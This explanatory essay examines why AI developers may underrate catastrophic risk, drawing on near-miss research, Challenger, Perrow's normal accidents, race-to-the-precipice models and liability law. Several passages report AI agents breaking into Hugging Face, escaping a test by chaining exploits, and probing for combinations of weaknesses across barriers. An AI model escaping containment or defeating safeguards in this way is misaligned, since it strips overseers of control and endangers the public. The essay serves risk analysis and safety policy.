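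Colleagues may also disagree because they have learned about the risk in different ways. In an example from Hertwig and colleagues, parents could read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after a certain vaccine. A doctor knew that figure too, but had also vaccinated many children without seeing a seizure. At an AI company, the people who write threat models are a little like the parents, and the people who ship products are more like the doctor. The doctor was right to be calm because the vaccine's risks were known and small, but the product team might not be.

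### Near misses

Near misses should change people's minds faster than quiet years do. Suppose there are ten near misses for every disaster. The person from the first example should expect a near miss in 10% of years if the higher estimate is right and in 0.1% of years if the lower one is. Exactly one near miss in five years should raise confidence in the higher estimate from 50% to about 98.5%. Five years without a near miss should lower it from 50% to about 37%, a much bigger change than five years without a disaster would justify.

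People often treat a near miss as a success. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, as well as NASA employees and contractors, to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and rated both quite differently from the one who had failed.

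Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses changed people's own decisions. Participants planned daily operations in a simulated space mission. They all saw the same failure data, but some also read a paragraph about past near misses, and those participants chose riskier options.

Dillon and Tinsley found that people felt safer after near misses but did not necessarily lower their estimate of the chance of failure. They concluded that participants were not simply treating survival as some evidence that the hazard was survivable, which would have been sensible. If they are right, an organisation could keep the same official probability of failure for years while its staff took more and more risks.

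The effect of a past near miss depends on how people interpret it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) used scenarios about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated later danger and took fewer precautions. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened countered this effect and encouraged precautions. In an article for PreventionWeb, the researchers call the first kind of near miss "resilient" and the second "vulnerable".

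It is less clear whether a "vulnerable" near miss makes people more careful than no near miss would. In a later hurricane experiment, reported in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) found that people who knew of a harmless near miss took less protective action than either people who knew of no near miss or people who knew of one with obvious bad consequences. The harmless near miss made people more optimistic but didn't change their general willingness to take risks. So a frightening account of a near miss may prevent complacency without adding much caution.

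Evidence from outside these scenarios points to the same tendency. Heinrich, Seifert and Then cite field data from 1978 suggesting that people who had escaped flood damage by luck were more willing to let their flood insurance lapse. The space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003 after a piece of insulating foam struck its wing during launch. Foam had come loose on at least seven earlier launches without disaster, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*. The same article describes research which found that NASA was better at recognising near misses when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project.

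People are sometimes right to be reassured when an incident ends well. Tinsley and colleagues count an event as a near miss only if its good outcome depended on chance. If an AI agent gets past one barrier and a second stops it as intended, the event is evidence that the second barrier works, though the first failed. If an employee happened to look at the right log file an hour before the agent would have reached the internet, the good outcome shows very little about the system. Investigators need to find out whether a barrier or luck prevented the harm before they tell staff how worried to be.

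### Disaster myopia and vivid events

Banks can go for decades between crises. In *Disaster Myopia in International Banking* (1986), the finance scholars Jack Guttentag and Richard Herring tried to explain why banks had lent so much to developing countries before the debt crisis that began with Mexico in 1982. They argued that lenders' estimates of the chance of a major shock fall as time passes since the last one, even if the real chance hasn't changed. Once the estimate is low enough, lenders treat the chance as zero. They then lend more and hold less capital against their loans, so the next shock does more damage.

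Guttentag and Herring based their explanation partly on the availability heuristic. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists who named it, found that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A crisis 40 years ago comes to mind less easily than last year's profits. Treating a small estimated probability as zero is especially dangerous when the potential harm is huge.

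However, heavy lending before a crisis doesn't prove that bankers misjudged the odds. A banker who expected a government rescue might lend just as much while knowing exactly how likely a default was. Disaster myopia is a plausible explanation of the historical record, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the description–experience gap, which researchers have tested in dozens of experiments.

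Availability can also make people overestimate a danger. After a plane crash dominates the news, flying feels more dangerous, though one crash barely changes the statistics. At AI companies, the vivid event of 2026 was when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Some increase in concern was reasonable, since the break-in was real evidence about the agents. But staff who now picture a hacking agent whenever they think of catastrophe may neglect a danger with no memorable example, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon.

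Vivid fiction and detailed scenarios might have a similar effect even without a real event. Safety researchers spend much of their working time imagining how AI could cause a catastrophe, so examples come to mind easily. Availability could therefore make some people in the field too worried and others too calm, but we can't tell from this which group has the better estimate.

### How organisations learn and forget

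An organisation can respond to an accident in ways that no individual can, for example by redesigning a part or rewriting a rule. *Failing to Learn?* (2010), by the management researchers Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai, studied organisations that launch rockets into orbit. It found that they learned more from failures than from successes, and that the lessons from failures faded more slowly. Engineers have to look for a cause when a launch fails, but they can overlook a weakness that didn't stop a launch from succeeding.

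After recent success, an organisation's decision-makers settle into established routines and put less effort into looking for improvements, according to Georgetown University's account of research on airlines by Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley.

AI developers can't wait to learn from the failures they fear most, because those failures would do too much harm. A rocket company can lose several uncrewed rockets and become safer each time. An AI developer has to learn from smaller failures instead, and those may have different causes. A company could become very good at stopping chatbots from insulting customers without learning anything about containing an agent that is trying to escape.

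Organisations can also lose what they have learned. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, used the pharmaceutical industry to study why serious errors recur. On their account, a company focuses on safety after a serious error, then drifts back to other goals such as innovation until another serious error restarts the cycle. This can happen without anyone deciding to care less about safety, because managers have limited time and a new product gradually takes up more of it.

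NASA's staff magazine, ASK Magazine (2013), described a similar drift. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, it said, NASA "fixed" many weaknesses and processes but never made the long-term change in culture that would have kept improving how its teams communicated and made decisions. The magazine called this a missed opportunity and warned that without such a change, an organisation is likely to return to its old behaviour. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, 17 years after Challenger. Poor memory was only one of the causes. Another, which sociologists have studied, was normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a breach of safety norms because no disaster has followed.

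### How much of this applies to AI developers

The table shows whom each group of researchers studied and one reason why the result might not carry over.

| Finding | Whom the researchers studied | Difference from AI development |
|---|---|---|
| People who learn from experience give rare events less weight | Volunteers choosing between gambles | Losses were tiny, and the odds were far higher than 1 in 10,000 |
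| People judge a lucky manager like a successful one | Students, NASA employees and contractors | Participants judged an imaginary project instead of their own |
| The interpretation of a near miss changes how careful people are | People with varying expertise, in storm and drilling scenarios | Storms are familiar hazards with a long record |
| Estimates of risk fade after a disaster | International banks | Banks have past crises to forget |
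| Organisations learn more from failure than from success | Organisations that launch rockets | Rockets fail often enough to teach engineers something |
| Attention to safety fades after a serious error | Pharmaceutical companies | Many drugs stay on sale for years, while AI models change within months |

The NASA participants are the closest match to AI developers, since they also worked on complex technology where failures have serious consequences. Despite their expertise, they rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one. The results on small samples should also apply fairly well to AI developers, because they depend mostly on arithmetic. In any field, a small sample of experience will often include no rare catastrophes.

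The psychological findings are harder to apply. *The Future of Decisions From Experience* (Olschewski et al., 2023) describes the usual laboratory task, in which people choose repeatedly between two options after seeing samples of numbers, as an experimental simplification. A release decision at a frontier developer involves meetings, test results, customers and arguments between colleagues. Some of those colleagues work full time on preventing catastrophe, and part of their job is to keep others from forgetting the risk.

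The average estimate of extinction risk rose slightly between AI Impacts' last two surveys of AI researchers, whereas disaster myopia would predict a decline as time passed without a catastrophe. This is only weak evidence against disaster myopia in AI. Models became much more capable over the same period, which could have raised estimates more than the passage of time lowered them. The surveys also measured opinions about a distant catastrophe, and Dillon and Tinsley's work suggests that people can take more risks without changing their stated probability.

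### How an AI company keeps its memory

If most of the people who lived through an incident leave, their successors can learn about it only from records and stories. Suppose a company has 1,000 staff when a serious incident happens, and a fifth of those remaining leave each year. After five years, about 330 are left. If the company has doubled in size by then, only about one employee in six was there for the incident. The others may have read a summary of it, but they have no experience of dealing with it.

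Turnover can also spread knowledge. Jacob Coxon, for instance, had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. An engineer who changes companies can bring knowledge of what went wrong at the last one, though confidentiality agreements may limit how much the new employer learns.

An incident database is a more dependable form of memory. It records what happened, why, and what stopped it from getting worse, so people who weren't there can learn from it. It can also combine the experience of several developers. If five developers each have a 10% yearly chance of a certain kind of near miss, independently of one another, any one of them has a 59% chance of going five years without seeing it. The chance that none of the five sees it in that time is about 7%. Sharing reports would greatly reduce the problem of small samples, at least for events common enough that some developer has seen them.

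The public AI Incident Database relies largely on news reports, so it will tend to omit near misses that developers catch internally and never announce. Staff may also not report a near miss if they see it as proof that the safeguards worked. Tinsley notes that many, if not most, man-made disasters follow near misses that organisations could have learned from but often didn't. She attributes this failure to learn sometimes to poor leadership, but also to more basic psychology.

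The wording of a report may also matter. "The monitoring system contained the agent" and "the agent was two minutes from reaching the internet" could both be true of the same event, but the hurricane experiments suggest that the first would make readers less careful. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, written for workplace safety professionals, says these professionals are almost the only people who routinely treat near misses as warnings before an accident happens. Other readers of an AI company's incident reports will probably need to be told explicitly how close the event came to causing serious harm and how much the outcome depended on luck.

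## How do organisations grow complacent about danger?

An organisation can drift into danger without anyone deciding to take a bigger risk. The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known account of this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which examines why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 despite engineers' warnings. She called the process normalisation of deviance, in which people repeatedly breach a safety norm without disaster and eventually stop seeing it as a breach. Some researchers and former staff think AI companies are now drifting in a similar way, though this is hard to prove before an accident.

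### How NASA came to launch Challenger

Rubber O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets. In the years before the accident, engineers found that the gas had eroded some of these seals. The design allowed for no erosion, and the engineers openly documented the anomaly.

But the shuttles kept coming home, so engineers and managers came to treat some erosion as acceptable. They then judged new damage against what earlier flights had survived instead of against the original design. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the launch schedule had also slipped several times, and that the pressure to catch up gradually reversed the burden of proof. By 1986, instead of engineers having to show that a flight was safe, anyone who wanted to stop a launch had to show that it was unsafe.

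On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, argued in a teleconference against launching Challenger the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared the boosters' seals could fail. Managers overruled them. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

NASA had flown the shuttle 24 times before without losing a crew, which sounds reassuring. But suppose the chance of disaster was 1 in 25 on every flight:

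Chance of 24 safe flights = (1 − 1/25)^24 ≈ 38%

A shuttle that dangerous would still have had a better than one-in-three chance of a perfect record. The safe flights were therefore weak evidence that the shuttle was safe, and the eroded seals were a direct sign that something was wrong.

Vaughan thought the people who approved the launch were competent and sincerely believed it was safe. She didn't think the managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to save money. So a company can be drifting even if its staff have good intentions. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reviews what past disasters can teach AI developers. (AUC is a common score for a model's performance.) It concludes from Challenger that dissenters need protected channels and real power over the decision, as well as the freedom to object.

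### Are AI companies drifting in the same way?

Barkett and colleagues take four mechanisms from the research on such failures and argue that all four operate in AI companies. Besides Challenger, they study the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019.

Production pressure makes safety work look like a delay. Boeing modified its 737 because designing a new aircraft would have taken longer and cost more, then added software called MCAS to compensate for the way larger engines changed the plane's handling. Barkett and colleagues see even stronger pressure in the competition among a few AI companies and between the United States and China. They claim that people at AI companies who want caution must now prove their case, as Thiokol's engineers had to. Their support for this is thin, because three of the four works they cite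 date from 2018 or earlier and can't show how today's companies decide on a release.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, argued that a 2025 OpenAI post on safety pushed the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, according to Fortune (2025). This is a critic's interpretation of one post. Under OpenAI's written safety framework, however, a model that reaches a capability threshold is supposed to wait until its safeguards are ready.

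An organisation gets false assurance from past success when it treats a lack of disasters as proof of safety. Kroll and colleagues recount that Boeing told regulators MCAS had performed well in a military tanker, although the version in the 737 MAX differed in important ways. When an AI company's model passes its tests and causes no trouble after release, the model seems safe and the tests seem adequate. But OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in new ways that the company's existing pre-deployment tests had missed.

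Barkett and colleagues say it is logically invalid to infer that a system is safe because no disaster has happened yet. That goes slightly too far, since a period without disaster is some evidence of safety, though weak.

Structural secrecy means the ordinary division of labour keeps information from the people who need it, even if nobody hides anything. At Three Mile Island, operators had got used to handling small faults without reporting or analysing them. When a valve stuck open and the instruments gave contradictory readings, the operators couldn't work out what was happening inside the reactor.

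As evidence of structural secrecy at AI companies, Barkett and colleagues rely mainly on the public departures of safety staff. In May 2024, Jan Leike resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment, saying the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). But Leike was an executive, so his complaint suggests that the leadership knew about the concerns and had other priorities, which is better evidence of production pressure than of secrecy. Outsiders would struggle to observe structural secrecy, and the evidence for it at AI companies is the weakest of the four.

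Weakened oversight contributed to the 737 MAX crashes. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was supposed to oversee, and FAA managers overruled agency engineers who raised concerns. AI companies similarly write, run and enforce most of their own safety tests. Weak oversight is the best documented of the four mechanisms because the companies publish their policies. Barkett and colleagues use the word "erosion", which fits less well here because AI companies never had a strong regulator. California's SB 53 and the EU Code have recently added some outside obligations.

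Drift can also spread from one company to another. In an industry with no mature safety standard, common practice becomes the standard. Fortune (2026) described one such worry in September 2026, after reports that OpenAI's Astra model used a new design called a looped transformer. Whether or not Astra's own reasoning had become harder to monitor, several safety experts feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until humans could no longer follow how models reason. This could happen without any single company making a reckless decision.

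### How strong is the comparison?

Barkett and colleagues chose their three cases because investigators had documented them exhaustively, which rarely happens for an organisation that hasn't failed. Suppose 1,000 companies work under heavy schedule pressure and three of them have a disaster. A researcher who studies only those three will find schedule pressure every time, even though the other 997 worked under the same pressure without a disaster. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases establish how drift works, but not how often it ends in failure.

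They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in all five areas it covered: oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. This makes it more likely that AI companies have these dynamics too, but it also makes the dynamics less useful as a warning sign. If nearly every high-risk organisation drifts to some degree, finding drift at an AI company does little to show how close it is to a disaster.

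Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they have no conclusive evidence of drift. We would expect staff resignations and rewritten safety policies at a company that is drifting, but also at one that is learning under difficult conditions. To tell the two apart, they suggest examining what prompts policy changes and how the policies change. Changes at a learning company should follow new safety information and make thresholds stronger or more precise, while changes at a drifting company should follow competitors' moves and make the language more permissive. As far as they knew, nobody had run this test when they proposed it. It could be hard to run, because a rival's launch and a safety incident may fall in the same month.

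They admit two further weaknesses in the analogy. An engineer can measure the erosion of an O-ring, but it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is an anomaly. AI developers are also much more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that racing forward at all costs seems absurd once one grasps the stakes. Awareness should help, but only if it gives somebody the power to stop a launch, which Thiokol's engineers lacked even though they were well aware of the risk from cold seals.

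### Are some accidents unavoidable?

Vaughan's account suggests that a better-run NASA might have grounded the shuttle. The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will eventually have a serious accident however well people run them. These systems are complex, so their parts can interact in ways nobody foresaw. They are also tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, though they may still be rare.

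Other researchers studied organisations that seemed to defy this prediction, which they call high-reliability organisations. Aircraft carriers and air traffic control, for example, run complex and dangerous operations with few serious accidents. According to Kroll and colleagues, such organisations investigate small irregularities, reward maintenance as well as innovation, and look for flaws in the system instead of someone to blame. They also have people check one another's work independently, while watching for new problems that the extra checks might create.

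If Perrow is right, an AI company should expect a serious accident to result from several small faults that each looked harmless. New safeguards may increase the danger by making the system more complex. The safest response is to make the system simpler or more loosely coupled, for instance by keeping agents off the live internet and leaving time between release stages, or to avoid building the most dangerous systems.

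The high-reliability research suggests that companies with good habits should have fewer serious accidents than careless ones. This would be hard to see in public records, because a company that looks for small faults will report more of them. For a few years, its record could look worse than that of a less careful rival.

Both sides would distrust a common way of calculating risk, in which engineers multiply the failure rates of separate safeguards. Suppose three barriers stand between an agent and the internet, and each fails 1 time in 100:

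Chance that all three fail, if they are independent = 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in a million

If a shared cause, such as one tired engineer setting up all three barriers, disables them together 1 time in 1,000, the total risk is about a thousand times higher than the calculated figure. Capable agents make this worse because they can search for a combination of weaknesses that gets past every barrier. They may be quite likely to find one even if it would almost never arise by chance. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test by chaining several exploits.

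The two theories are compatible if we treat them as answers to different questions. Perrow asked whether an organisation can eliminate the chance of a serious accident, and the high-reliability researchers asked how far it can reduce that chance. Good habits could cut a 1% yearly risk to 0.1%, but a serious accident would still be likely over a long enough period (about a 63% chance over 1,000 years). That tenfold reduction would be a major success for plane crashes, but it may not be enough for a disaster that could kill millions. If it isn't, Perrow's question of whether to build the system becomes the important one.

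They still disagree about how much organisations can achieve in practice. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of US nuclear weapons, which had never produced an accidental nuclear detonation. He found enough close calls to conclude that Perrow's theory fitted the record better. The high-reliability research also has the opposite selection problem to the one in Barkett and colleagues' paper. Its subjects were organisations with good safety records, and some of them may have been lucky.

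An AI company would also find it hard to copy the safety practices of an aircraft carrier. The carrier's crew repeats the same operations thousands of times with equipment that changes slowly, so it learns what normal operation looks like. A frontier developer can still investigate anomalies and have people check each other's work, but its models change so often that it has less time to learn which anomalies matter.

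### David Robinson and the case for trial and error

David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current *Preparedness Framework* and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches. He resigned after three and a half years and in October 2026 published an essay in The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He blamed a fast-paced culture that raises the risk of failures, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

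Robinson mainly criticised "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, watching for problems and then improving its safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports his argument that waiting for problems to emerge effectively guarantees failures. In an interview transcribed in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said that the method had worked well for chatbots, but he thinks it no longer works for agents that take actions in the world.

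Robinson wants AI companies to run more like busy airports or nuclear power stations, with enough redundancy that one mistake can't cause a disaster. If a tired mechanic ticks the wrong box, something else should catch the error before the plane takes off. In passages of his essay quoted by the AI blogger thezvi, he writes that, as far as he knows, he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience in keeping aircraft safe or preventing reactor meltdowns.

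Redundancy wouldn't solve everything on Robinson's list. He also wants new science to ensure that more capable models make safe choices when nobody is looking, which he says nobody currently knows how to do. Aviation experts could help a company contain a model more securely, but they don't know any better than anyone else how to make the model trustworthy outside that containment.

OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that OpenAI is also working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. This answers the charge that OpenAI never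 slows down, but a company that pauses after every problem can still be working by trial and error.

Robinson gives one person's account, but Joshua Achiam of OpenAI publicly called the core of Robinson's critique "substantial and correct". Achiam agreed that safety practices that worked for 2025's models can't prevent serious incidents with the current ones. He has little reason to concede that about his own company unless he believes it.

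OpenAI made a serious case for iterative deployment, the release of models step by step, in a 2025 post quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. The company used to think of artificial general intelligence as a sudden leap, so it practised for it by treating weak systems with great caution. It withheld GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, in which case the best way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. Gradual release also gives society time to adapt.

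An OpenAI employee known as roon made the argument more bluntly in a reply to Brundage. He wrote that if AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, people will have learned this thanks to iterative deployment. The internal trial of OpenAI's long-running model partly supports him. Use of the model revealed failures that tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access and built new tests. But OpenAI found these failures through limited use inside the company, so the episode supports careful trials more than public release.

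Brundage, who now regrets helping to spread the term, accepts that some things can only be learned from experience. He objects to shipping a product with flaws the company already knows about, which speeds up the release without teaching anyone anything new. This distinction seems right, although a company in a hurry can usually claim that it expects to learn something.

The approach also depends on failures staying small enough to survive. Suppose each launch has a 1% chance of a serious failure. Over 12 launches, the number Robinson oversaw, the chance of at least one is:

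1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 11%

A company might reasonably accept the risk that a chatbot will give some users bad advice, because it can fix the problem afterwards. It may not get that chance if the failure is an agent that nobody can shut down. Robinson and OpenAI agree that trial and error worked in the past, so they mainly disagree about how close the technology is to failures that may be impossible to fix.

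### When a finished safety process makes people overconfident

A company can complete every step of its safety process and still be unsafe. Kroll and colleagues recommend many of the usual exercises, such as rehearsing incidents or holding a "premortem", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why. But they argue that the process can itself become a hazard, because people who come away thinking they have "solved" safety may stop looking for the problems the exercises missed.

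Chernobyl is an extreme example. The reactor exploded in 1986 during a planned safety test. Staff had delayed the test for many hours so the plant could keep supplying power to factories rushing to meet their quotas. The delay left the reactor in a dangerous state that the late shift didn't recognise.

Silicon Valley Bank's internal stress test worked at first. It showed that a rise in interest rates could badly hurt the bank's bond portfolio. The risk department then changed core assumptions in the model. Checking only whether the bank had a risk model would not have revealed this. About two and a half years after the change, rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and a run by depositors destroyed it.

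An AI company could make the same mistake with its safety reports. A long report can show that staff ran dozens of tests without showing that any result could have stopped the launch. Kroll and colleagues warn that a large volume of irrelevant or incorrect documents can be worse than none, because it hides the decisions that matter. Appointing a critic has a similar weakness. In experiments on team decisions, a devil's advocate had little effect when colleagues could tell the person was only playing a role.

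Kroll and colleagues draw on disasters in other industries and treat the effect of documentation on AI risk as an open empirical question, so this evidence does not prove that safety reports make AI companies careless. They also reject speculation about existential risk from future AI, and would probably object to using their work as evidence about human extinction. Their argument applies more directly to failures of systems that companies already run.

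Removing a safety process usually leaves no process at all, which is worse. The value of a process depends on whether a bad result changes anything, and Kroll and colleagues suggest that leaders decide this before the result comes in. Large technology companies already do something similar to keep their websites running. Engineers agree on an "error budget", the amount of downtime they will tolerate, and new features may have to wait if a service exceeds it. Managers can often override the rule, but they then have to explain the decision in a formal review.

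An AI company could similarly decide in advance which test results would delay a launch, and make any override difficult and visible. It couldn't copy the budget itself, which relies on websites being able to go down many times and recover. The system also works partly because reliability is good for business, which gives leaders a reason to keep their promise. When safety conflicts with a company's interests, Kroll and colleagues expect that pressure to keep such promises will have to come from outside the company.

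## What do developers' incentives reward?

A developer that holds back a model to make it safer bears the full cost of the delay but shares the benefit with everyone else. Even managers who judge the danger correctly may therefore invest too little in safety. Competition makes this worse because a less careful rival may get ahead. Liability law does too, because a company can't pay more in damages than it owns. Reputation, staff and regulators encourage caution, though much of their pressure comes only after something has visibly gone wrong.

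### The race to the precipice

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out the best-known model of such competition in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams race to build the first transformative AI, and only the first one counts. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down:

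Score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and explains that s is a team's probability of avoiding disaster. If the winner chose an s of 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30%.

A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, but considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

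Suppose none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, even its own. Extra safety helps a team in the 1/n of cases where it wins. But each unit of safety also cuts its chance of winning by about 1/μ, and losing to an equally safe rival costs it e × s. In equilibrium these balance:

1/n = e × s/μ, so s = μ/(n × e), up to a maximum of 1

With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, both choose a safety level of one half, so the risk of disaster is 50%.

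If every team can see every other team's capability, the leader can keep only as much safety as its lead in capability, because under full enmity the runner-up is willing to drop all its precautions to catch up. With two teams, that lead averages one third, so the risk rises to 67%.

| Teams (e = 1, μ = 1) | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if everybody knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|
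| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |

These percentages depend entirely on the chosen values and are not forecasts. If two teams halve their enmity, the risk falls from 50% to zero in the first case and from 67% to about 42% in the second. A higher μ also lowers the risk, because the outcome of the race then depends more on skill and less on cutting corners.

More rivals usually make the race more dangerous, but a third team can slightly reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and enmity between teams is very low. The best of three teams is likely to be more skilled than the best of two, and it can use some of that skill to improve safety.

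### Which assumptions matter

In the model, safety work always slows a team down, the first team to finish takes the whole prize, and teams choose their safety level once, without making agreements. Real developers release one AI system after another and share the market, and some safety work makes a product more reliable and easier to sell. These differences weaken the pressure to skimp on safety. But any of several real companies could cause a disaster, not only the winner as in the model.

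Developers' incentives also depend on who would be harmed. In another race model, *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who skip precautions move faster and save money but bear the risk themselves. That describes a company ruined by its own faulty product better than it describes a pandemic.

When a catastrophe would harm everyone, its size may not deter any developer from risking it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which players deploy early however large the catastrophe would be. Suppose a rival is about to release a dangerous system whatever a developer does. If the developer waits, it faces much the same danger and also comes second. Doubling the size of the catastrophe makes deploying and waiting worse by about the same amount, so it doesn't make waiting more attractive.

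This reasoning fails if the developer's restraint would make its rival more careful, or if a second racer adds to the danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing increases the risks and makes opponents more likely to race, so it is not in a racer's own interest. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how rivals respond to restraint, and the models have to include an assumption about this.

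### Losses bigger than the company

A company with no rivals would still have too little reason to prevent the largest disasters. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 yearly risk of a disaster that would cost society $2 trillion. It can't pay more than it is worth, and limited liability generally protects its shareholders' other property.

Society's expected loss = 1/1,000 × $2 trillion = $2 billion a year

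The company's expected loss = 1/1,000 × $500 billion = $0.5 billion a year

Suppose the company could remove the risk for $1 billion a year. After paying for the safeguards, society would be $1 billion a year better off, but the shareholders would be $0.5 billion a year worse off, so a company that cares only about its shareholders' money would have no reason to pay. The shareholders' loss would be even larger if no court would find the company liable, or if no working court remained after the catastrophe.

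Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed two remedies in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). One is to award punitive damages, which go beyond the harm done, when a smaller accident shows that a developer was running a much larger risk. In the illustration, $1.5 billion of society's yearly expected loss never reaches the company. If the same carelessness also has a 10% chance each year of causing a small accident, the damages that would close the gap are:

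$1.5 billion ÷ 0.1 = $15 billion per small accident

The company could pay that, and it would then have good reason to spend $1 billion a year on safety. But a court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened. The US Supreme Court has also indicated that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation for the actual harm, so a $15 billion award for a small accident might not survive an appeal.

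Weil's other remedy is compulsory insurance. An insurer charges for the risk every year, before any disaster, and can offer a lower premium in return for better safeguards. This closes the gap only if the cover is large enough, and $2 trillion is more than insurers could provide. Aon, an insurance broker, put the capital of the world's reinsurers at about $715 billion at the end of 2024, and they need it for hurricanes and earthquakes too. A government could cover losses above some limit, but unless it charged the developer for that cover, taxpayers would take on the risk for free.

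Some insurers have been moving away from covering AI risks. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related claims, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions. Insurers worry especially about one faulty model causing thousands of claims at once. Specialist cover does exist, such as a policy sold at Lloyd's of London for losses caused by chatbot errors, but this market doesn't yet put a price on the risk of AI causing a pandemic.

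### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

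These conditions permit much less than simply copying the least careful company. But OpenAI decides whether it has met them, and the third uses a form of marginal-risk reasoning by counting a rival's release as part of the baseline. If several developers wrote such clauses, one careless release could weaken standards at all of them. Google DeepMind had made a similar reservation two months earlier, writing that its adoption of its own safety protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

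Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to pause training if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, whatever its competitors did. According to Semafor, the new policy no longer commits Anthropic to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping wouldn't help anyone if competitors were advancing rapidly. On this view, a careful developer that stops alone lets less careful ones take the lead and loses its influence over them.

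Chris Painter of METR told TIME that he feared danger could now build up gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Tying a pause to a company's lead is also a problem, because the new policy no longer requires a pause in a close race, when a developer is most tempted to cut corners.

Anthropic's reasoning has some force, since a pause by one company does little good if another soon releases an equally dangerous model. It has less force when the danger comes from the company's own model, for instance during training, because stopping would then remove a risk that nobody else was about to create. Amodei still promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why the company would recognize that situation and act on it.

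### What rewards caution

Anthropic's main answer to the race model is what its chief executive calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sees a similar effect among customers and the press.

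This is plausible because frontier developers compete hard for a small pool of researchers, but the account comes from someone recruiting for his own company. thezvi suspects that some candidates name a practice to fit in, which would give other companies a false idea of how much it matters. Amodei also concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. A safety practice that spreads through the industry may prevent fewer deaths than the faster race causes, and nobody has measured either effect.

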